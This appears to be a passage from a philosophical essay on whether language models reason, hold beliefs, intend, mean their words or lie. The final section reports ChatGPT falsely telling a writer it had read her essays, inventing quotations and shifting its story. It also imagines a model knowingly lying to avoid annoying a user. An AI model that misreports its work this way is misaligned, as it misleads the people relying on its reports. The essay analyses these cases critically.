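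This argument depends mainly on the claim that the model relies on learned associations between words, and less on the word "stochastic" than it seems to. Floridi and colleagues themselves point out that whether a process is random can depend on the level at which we describe it. In their example, Jones wears a suit exactly when his morning coin toss comes up heads, so his clothes look random to anyone who doesn't know about the coin and predictable to anyone who does. Similarly, a language model becomes predictable if the software always picks the most probable token, but that wouldn't make the model reason if it didn't already. Floridi and colleagues also concede that their own level of description may not capture everything.

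Floridi and colleagues explain why models sometimes beat people at reasoning tests by comparing a model to a student who has seen so many worked examples that he can solve new problems in the same format. They expect him to fail when a problem has an unfamiliar twist. The kiwi example fits this explanation well, but the October manuscripts fit it badly, at least where Lean has confirmed the proofs, because the known formats hadn't been enough to solve those open problems. Floridi and colleagues also write that a language model "proves nothing", which is hard to defend by late 2026. Proofs are deductive, however, so a model could be good at them and still be only imitating abduction.

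An example from Lindsey and colleagues bears directly on abduction. They described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman thirty weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The description didn't name any disease, but features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that can affect sight, were active inside the model. Features for gallbladder and bile disorders, which would explain some of the same symptoms, were active more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile disorder.

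So the model had formed an unwritten hypothesis and used it to choose a question that would help confirm it. This is more than imitating the way explanations sound, since the text contained no explanation to imitate. It is at least weak abduction, unless we insist that the model understand what a disease is. There is less evidence for the strong form. Two hypotheses were active and the better one prevailed, but perhaps only because textbooks connect it more closely with those symptoms.

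One way to test whether a model compares explanations would be to add a fact that counts against the favoured one without mentioning a rival. Suppose the driver tells the model that a mechanic fitted a new battery yesterday and that the headlights are bright. Someone comparing explanations would rule out the battery and reconsider the oil. A model that only continues the usual story about cold mornings should tend to blame the battery again. Current chatbots would probably pass this easy test, and Floridi and colleagues could reply that the training data contains this pattern too. A harder test would use an invented machine, described in the prompt, whose faults nobody has written about. If tracing then showed that the new fact weakened one hypothesis inside the model and that this changed the answer, it would be hard to defend the claim that the model only appears to perform abduction.

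Floridi and colleagues' claim that models don't verify their hypotheses unless someone adds other systems is partly out of date. thezvi reports that the traces from October show a large part of the model's effort going into verification. Adding other systems, in their view, only proves that the model itself isn't reasoning. But a doctor who orders a blood test also relies on something outside her head, and she reasons both when she decides that the test is worth ordering and when she changes her diagnosis because of the result. We can look for the same two things in a model that has access to a laboratory, a search engine or Lean.

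## Whether a thinker needs both, and what may be said of a machine that has one

Stoljar and Zhang conclude that ChatGPT doesn't think because its opinions, if it had any, wouldn't support the conclusions it drew from them. Their argument is short:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

Both premises can be true if ChatGPT doesn't think, even though they look inconsistent. Mathematicians use the same pattern of argument to show that there is no largest whole number. If there were one, no whole number would be larger, but adding 1 to it would give a larger one.

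Gottlieb and colleagues call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct. They count an inference as correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends in.

### Opinions about words

Stoljar and Zhang defend the second premise on the grounds that ChatGPT learnt everything from text, so the beliefs it started from would always be about statistical patterns among tokens. If it concluded that Paris is in France, it would do so from something like the belief that "France" often comes after "Paris is in". That would confuse a word with the thing it stands for. Facts about the word "Paris", such as that it has five letters, don't generally tell us about the city.

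Stoljar and Zhang allow that ChatGPT's conclusions might be about words too, in which case its inferences could be correct. But drawing correct conclusions about words is still thinking, so the argument would then show only that ChatGPT doesn't think about the world.

Patterns in text can also be evidence about the world. Someone who found "Paris is in France" in a thousand books would have an excellent reason to believe it, provided she also believed that authors usually get such things right. Gottlieb and colleagues don't pursue this reply. It has a limit, because ChatGPT would also need that belief about authors, which is not just a belief about tokens.

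A better reply is that a system's training doesn't settle what its internal states are about. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone predicting the words of a physics textbook would do better if they understood some physics. They add that we already accept that programs trained to recognise patterns in images represent aspects of the world. When researchers replaced a model's features for Texas with features for California, it named Sacramento instead of Austin, as we would expect if the features concerned places. The result isn't conclusive, because the features might concern only talk about places. But the second premise depends on the stronger claim that a model's states are never about anything except text, and nobody has shown that.

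### Bad inferences

Stoljar and Zhang support the first premise by imagining a creature that "in no case at all" responds correctly to its evidence. They think we should sooner conclude that it doesn't think than that it thinks but is always irrational.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a creature can be irrational in this sense only by making incorrect inferences, which are still inferences. The word "incorrect" doesn't work like "kosher" in "kosher bacon", which isn't really bacon. Someone who sees a straight stick in water as bent still sees the stick. Similarly, a mind might have a built-in rule that takes it from "If it rained, the streets are wet" and "The streets are wet" to "It rained". The rule is bad, since a burst pipe could have wetted the streets, but a mind that followed it would still be inferring. So if ChatGPT were irrational, it would be a thinker.

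This is right about any single inference, but it doesn't follow that all of a creature's inferences could be bad. Ryle observed that there can be counterfeit coins only where there are genuine ones, and bad inferences may likewise require good ones. If a creature's supposed beliefs never gave any support to its conclusions, we would have little reason to attribute those beliefs to it rather than others. Gottlieb and colleagues don't answer this worry.

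But the worry supports much less than Stoljar and Zhang's premise. Their definition of rationality requires most of a thinker's inferences to be correct, and their example is a creature that gets none right. A student who gets four inferences in ten right isn't rational by this definition, but he obviously thinks. The example supports only the claim that a thinker must get some inferences right. To reach their conclusion from that, they would have to show that ChatGPT gets none right, and their only reason for thinking so is the claim that its beliefs would all be about words.

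### Four ways to change a model

Gottlieb and colleagues don't think language models reason either. They argue that if models have thoughts at all, one thought leads to another only by association. They rely on the poisoned lutefisk test, under which extinction or counterconditioning can change an association but reasons can't. They then go through the ways people can change what a trained model does.

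Developers can continue a model's original training. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical but nonsensical sentence, would always follow "sleep" with "furiously". If developers then trained it on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", its weights would gradually shift until it wrote "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues count this as extinction.

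Developers can also fine-tune a model, for instance by having people rate its answers. If the model tends to reply "that's a stupid question", low ratings will gradually stop it from doing so. Gottlieb and colleagues call this counterconditioning and compare it to using a shock collar to keep a dog in the yard. On their account, the low score only has to discourage the behaviour, so the model needn't feel anything.

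A third method is to change a setting such as the temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At a higher temperature, a model that always answered "France" when asked where Paris is might write "France, which is in Europe". Gottlieb and colleagues set this method aside because it doesn't target any particular step from one thought to another. They compare it to electrodes that make a person think of food whenever she tries to solve an equation. The electrodes would disrupt both her reasoning and her associations, so we couldn't use them to distinguish the two.

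The last case is conversation, which Gottlieb and colleagues admit is the hardest for them. A user can write that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and ask what goes with 4. The model answers 9, apparently by extracting the rule from the examples (double the number and add 1). Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning and not much like association.

Gottlieb and colleagues' account of fine-tuning faces an objection they don't discuss. Developers now train models on problems with known answers and reward the correct ones. By Gottlieb and colleagues' standard this is counterconditioning, but so is marking a pupil's long division right or wrong. The pupil may learn a method this way and then have a reason for each step. So even if rewards can change how someone gets from one thought to another, that doesn't show that he gets there by association. Slocum and colleagues'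 experiment also fits poorly with extinction. After training on a false claim, their models often relied on it in estimates about related matters, more than we would expect if training only adjusted links between particular words.

A step is associative under this test if only extinction and counterconditioning can change it directly. The whole argument therefore depends on whether a user can also change the step in conversation by giving the model a reason. If so, the step fails the test, whatever happens in training.

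### Frozen weights and a ferry timetable

Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish a reason that merely counts in favour of doing something from a reason for which someone does it. Vegetables are good for us, but a boy may eat his only to please his parents. They argue that nothing a user tells a model can be a reason of the second kind:

1. Something can be a model's reason for a step only if the model believes it.
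2. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights.
3. The weights don't change during a conversation.
4. So nothing a user says in a conversation can become the model's reason for a step in it.

They cite Chalmers for the second step, who places lasting beliefs in the model's weights. They deny that a conversation can add to a model's beliefs, but they don't deny that models have beliefs.

Suppose a woman asks a model to plan a Sunday on an island for her and her mother, and says the last ferry back leaves at 16:10. The model plans the outward crossing, the bus, lunch, a beach and several other things before it reaches the castle at the tenth step. The afternoon tour starts at 14:30 and lasts 75 minutes, and the walk to the harbour takes 35. They would reach the harbour ten minutes after the ferry left, so the model books the morning tour and moves the beach to the afternoon. The woman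 then writes that she was looking at the winter timetable, and that the last ferry leaves at 18:30. The model moves the castle back to the afternoon and leaves lunch where it was.

Current chatbots can do this, and we would expect an inference to respond in this way. A single sentence changed the plan and another changed it back, without repetition or reward, and only the parts that depended on the ferry changed. The woman who learnt that someone had poisoned her lutefisk gave up her conclusion about the fish in the same way. Gottlieb and colleagues have to say that the sentence about the ferry caused the change of plan but wasn't the model's reason for it. They infer this from where beliefs are stored, and nothing in the model's behaviour suggests it.

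The weakest point is the move from "not a lasting belief" to "not a reason". A driver who brakes because she sees that the light has turned red has a reason, though she will have forgotten the light within a minute and perhaps never stored anything about it. She needs a judgement, not a lasting belief. Gottlieb and colleagues count judgements as thoughts but don't consider whether a judgement could be a model's reason. Chalmers places a model's judgements in its activations, which change with every token. If such a judgement could be a reason, step 1 is false as it stands, and frozen weights don't prevent a model from having reasons. The model doesn't have to keep the judgement in place for ten steps, because the sentence about the ferry is still in the context and the model can use it again, as a person rereads a timetable.

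They consider a less demanding standard, on which a conversation gives a model reasons if it directs the model's attention. They reply, following the philosopher Susanna Siegel, that attention can be rational or irrational only when an inference controls it, as when a recruiter skips parts of a CV because of a conclusion she drew from a prejudice. So we would have to know whether models infer before we could apply this standard. That is a fair objection, but the ferry example doesn't rely on the claim about attention.

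### What the context can hold

Whether a model "changes" while it reads depends partly on how we describe it. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) studied one block of a language model, in which one layer brings in information from the context and the next multiplies the result by weights. They proved that running the block with the context gives exactly the same output as running it without the context but with slightly different weights.

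Simple numbers show how this can be. Suppose the weight is 3 and the input without any context is 2, so the output is 6. The context raises the input to 3, and the output becomes 9. We would get the same 9 by leaving the input at 2 and raising the weight to 4.5. With lists of numbers in place of single ones, *a* for the input without the context, *d* for the change the context makes to it and *W* for the table of weights, the equation is

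W(a + d) = (W + (Wd)aᵀ/‖a‖²) a

The expression in brackets is the substitute table of weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every block and every token. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to current designs and reports that a Gemma 3 model with substitute weights and no context produced the same tokens as the original model did with the context.

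This makes it harder to treat the fixed weights as decisive, because what the model does next depends on the weights and the context together, and we can assign the context's contribution to either. It doesn't prove that a model acquires beliefs as it reads. The algebra would work for almost any device that multiplies its input by something, and the substitute weights depend on *a*, so they change from one token to the next, unlike a lasting opinion.

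Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that a belief needn't be inside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, remembers the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because he always has his notebook with him, consults it easily, and automatically trusts what he reads in it.

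A language model can consult its context even more easily than Otto can consult his notebook. But a model doesn't automatically accept everything in its context. If a user writes that the earth is flat, a good model disagrees, so at most the sentences it accepts could count as beliefs. The context also lasts only as long as the conversation. Notes that a chatbot saves and rereads in later conversations are more like Otto's notebook. If the system stores the summer timetable, uses it to plan every later trip and corrects it when the timetable changes, then it has a lasting record outside its weights that guides its plans and is open to evidence.

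Critics of Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. They would presumably say that the chatbot has a good record but no opinion. But once Otto reads the address, it becomes his reason for going to 53rd Street. A model's context could likewise give it reasons, whether or not the context contains beliefs.

Not everything in a model's context works like a reason, though. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them talk with another model, then asked the same questions again. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5's stated answers had shifted in 54.7 per cent of cases. They also gave the models tasks where their choice of software tool implied taking a side, and GPT-5's choices shifted in 40.6 per cent of cases.

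GPT-5 changed its stated answers in 72.7 per cent of cases when the other model tried to persuade it with information, 65.7 per cent when the other model appealed to empathy, and 64.4 per cent when it cited prominent people. We might expect bigger differences if GPT-5 had been responding only to the quality of the reasons, although empathy may be relevant to a moral dilemma. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its answers less often, in 27.2 per cent of cases when given information and 15.1 per cent when prominent people were cited. These results support the view that what a model reads can change what it says and does, and suggest that any opinions it forms this way on moral questions are easy to change.

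### Whether each kind of thinking needs the other

A reasoner has to keep some things fixed while reasoning. A woman who tests 389 for factors can conclude that it is prime only if, when she tries 19, she still accepts that 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 have failed. She can forget all this as soon as she has finished. So she has to accept some things for a few minutes, but she may only be supposing them. She also doesn't need a belief for every rule she follows, as the tortoise's notebook showed.

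People with severe amnesia can follow an argument even though they will not remember its conclusion. This doesn't show that a being with no lasting opinions could reason, because these people keep old opinions about numbers and the things around them. If Davidson was right that a thought is about oaks only because the thinker has many other beliefs about trees, then a being without lasting opinions would have nothing to reason about. Someone who rejects Davidson's view can accept that a machine reasons even if it takes all its premises from the user and keeps nothing.

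Opinions depend on reasoning more directly. In "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978), the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that beliefs combine with one another in inference more freely than other information in the mind does. A speaker's grasp of her language's grammar guides every sentence she utters, but she can't use it as a premise about anything else. The controller beside the bridge has the same limitation. If it stored the statements that a bridge with loose bolts isn't safe and that this bridge has loose bolts, alongside its record that the bridge is safe, it would still raise the barrier. If it could infer from these statements that the bridge isn't safe, and stop the lorries, it would be more reasonable to say that it had an opinion about the bridge.

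A state from which nothing ever followed would hardly be an opinion, so a thinker with opinions needs some capacity for inference. That capacity can be idle, since a sleeping man keeps his opinions, and it can be slight. Vogt's cat, which thinks there is a mouse over there, might show it by going round the other side of the sofa to cut the mouse off.

This is a problem for Gottlieb and colleagues, who argue that language models only associate but leave open whether they have beliefs. They accept that linking the idea of a lawyer with the idea of being unscrupulous isn't thinking that lawyers are unscrupulous. Association could also link whole sentence-like thoughts, but they say it would be odd for a mind to have thoughts with that structure and never use the structure for anything else. So if language models only associated, they would probably have few opinions or none.

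### Which words a machine earns

A machine that reasons but doesn't hold opinions, or holds opinions but doesn't reason, can be described with only some of the words we use for people who do both. The table gives the strict sense of each word, because people also use these words loosely, as when they say that a phone "knows" their address.

| Word | Does it need an opinion? | Does it need reasoning? | What else it needs |
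|---|---|---|---|
| Works out | Only while the work lasts | Yes | A correct result |
| Knows | Yes | Not at the time | Truth, reached by more than luck |
| Understands a subject | Yes, many | Yes | Success with unfamiliar questions |
| Intends | Yes, about what the action will do | Only a little | Commitment to a plan |
| Means what it says | Yes | No | Words that have a meaning |
| Lies | Yes, that the statement is false | No | An assertion, usually meant to deceive |

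Saying "the model worked out that they would miss the ferry" is a weaker claim than saying "the model knows when the ferry leaves". The first can be true even if the model retains nothing after the conversation ends. For the second, the model should give the same answer when users reword the question, and that answer should rest on something better than a lucky guess. Saying that the model "understands" ferries is the strongest claim, because someone who understands ferries has opinions about them and can also say what would happen if the tide were unusually low.

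Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* why "intends" is hard to apply to chatbots. Forming an intention settles a question. Someone who intends to travel on Friday stops considering invitations for that day, even if she misses a better one as a result. A chatbot chooses text that scores well by a standard learnt in training, and that standard may have nothing to do with what the text conveys. Stone and Stojnić imagine a system that scores "Yes" answers highly. When someone who favours P asks whether P or Q is right, it replies "Yes, it's P" if P is right, and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right.

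This is a good reason not to read an intention into every sentence a model writes. It is less convincing for a model that works for hours on repairing a program, keeps to its plan and rejects steps that would interfere with it. It would be fairly natural to say that such a model intends to fix the program, and an observer could check whether the plan governs what it does.

Intending to make somebody believe something is more demanding. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that language models can't have intentions about other people's minds, though he takes no position on whether they can have intentions at all. He starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that nobody can learn causes from correlations alone. For example, church records from Murcia, Spain, show that between 1600 and 1836 rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day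 if the church had prayed for it during the previous month. We can't tell from this correlation whether the prayers brought the rain or droughts led to both. Tiehen infers that language models can't understand causes, because they learn from correlations in text. Since beliefs and desires cause actions, he argues, models can't understand those either, and so can't intend to produce a belief in a reader, as anyone who asserts something must.

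Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers dispute the first step. One reason to doubt it is that text contains reports of experiments and plain statements that droughts made people pray, as well as correlations. Pearl could answer that nobody can use such statements without already having the idea of a cause. That may be so, but the example of Murcia doesn't show that training can't produce the idea.

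### Whether its sentences mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's words have no meaning. If they are right, the model can't mean what it says. Suppose Sita sees a dark shape, takes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The shape is actually a cricket bat, and everyone else can see this and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said is still false, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words, because any sound could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to connect a speaker's use of it with the conventions of one. The intention can be implicit, as long as Sita's concept of the animal explains why she used the word.

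They deny that language models have even implicit intentions of this sort. A model's tokens often aren't words, and "bat" has the same code number whichever kind of bat the text is about. The model learns only to predict these tokens. They argue that if it believes anything, its beliefs are about tokens. They add that a network of the same design could just as well process proteins.

The point about "bat" is true only at the start of processing. Stone and Stojnić explain that later layers represent a word differently depending on the words around it, so "racket" in a tennis report gets a different representation from "racket" in a complaint about noise. When a model answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly, the state that leads it to write "bat" will differ from the state that leads it to write "bat" in a cricket report. This comes close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita.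 They can still insist that neither state is about bats, but that repeats Stoljar and Zhang's claim about words and needs its own defence.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe a woman who reads on a bad website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model might get names in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that she must also intend to use the name as those people do. If she had just liked the sound and given the name to her pet aardvark, it wouldn't refer to the mathematician.

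Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on this view, a model telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score might be referring to a famous boxer. Others propose that a model means *and* by "and" because it uses the word as logic requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical switch can follow the same pattern without meaning anything. They accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning although the photocopier intends nothing, but only because the copier preserves what Carson meant. But they argue that a language model responds to statistical patterns and not to meaning. If the people who wrote its training data had spoken a language with the grammar of English but quite different meanings, it would probably have learnt the same weights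 and produced the same sentences.

In their view, we pretend that a competent speaker produced a model's sentences, as we would if an ant's trail happened to spell out a sentence. The pretence is often useful because it lets us learn facts from the sentences, such as that bats fly.

Stone and Stojnić think that words can mean something without the right intention behind them. A doctor might text "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse by mistake, meaning it for his child. If the nurse then tests a patient, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. Similarly, someone who says "tennis bat" when they intend to say "tennis racket" has still used the word "bat". On this view, a sentence has its ordinary meaning if it uses conventional words with the right history, whatever its producer had in mind.

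The examples show that what a speaker intends on a particular occasion can differ from what the words mean. But the doctor and the person who says "tennis bat" both intend to speak English, so neither case shows that words could have meaning without any intentions behind them. A station's automatic departure board is a better example. If it shows a train at 16:10 and the train leaves at 15:50, the board is wrong, though nobody intended that particular message. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could trace its meaning to the engineers who designed the messages, which they couldn't do for a chatbot. But people have to be able to call a chatbot's sentence false to complain about it, and Stone and Stojnić's view explains this more simply than a pretence does. Calling the sentence false doesn't commit anyone to saying that the chatbot meant it.

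### A false answer

In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and gave it links to them. Stone and Stojnić report that it praised the first one as "a stunning piece". When she grew suspicious and asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." It hadn't read any of them, and it went on to quote lines she hadn't written.

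If this was a lie, ChatGPT believed it had not read the essays and said it had. The reply looks like a lie because a person in its position would surely know whether she had read them. But ChatGPT may have had no state that recorded whether the text had arrived. The invented quotations don't help to decide whether it lied, since they might have come from a liar or from a system that produces whatever usually follows such a question.

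If it was an honest error, ChatGPT believed it had read the essays, but there is little sign of this either. When Guinzburg pointed out that the lines weren't hers, it eventually wrote that it had been unable to open one of the essays and had never seen the passages she mentioned. From a person, this would be a confession and would show what they had known all along. But ChatGPT also implied that it had read the essays on another website, which was false too. Its account seems to have changed to suit each complaint, and nothing suggests that it held the same opinion throughout about what it had read.

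So the reply was probably neither a lie nor a mistaken opinion. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for talk whose speaker doesn't care whether it is true. That description fits better, although not caring is also an attitude, and ChatGPT may have had no attitude at all. The sentence was false and misled Guinzburg, and she could hold OpenAI responsible for that without settling what ChatGPT believed.

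Other false answers should be described differently. It is reasonable to call the 16:10 ferry time an error, because the model relied on it at every relevant step when planning the day on the island and dropped it when the woman corrected it. Suppose instead that a model tries to open an essay and gets a message that the page is unavailable. It tries twice more, writes in its reasoning trace that the user will be annoyed if it admits this, and then tells her that it has read every word. It has used the fact that the page didn't open in deciding what to do, and has told her the opposite because it expected her to be annoyed. Anyone who accepts that a machine can have opinions and intentions would have good reason to call that a lie.
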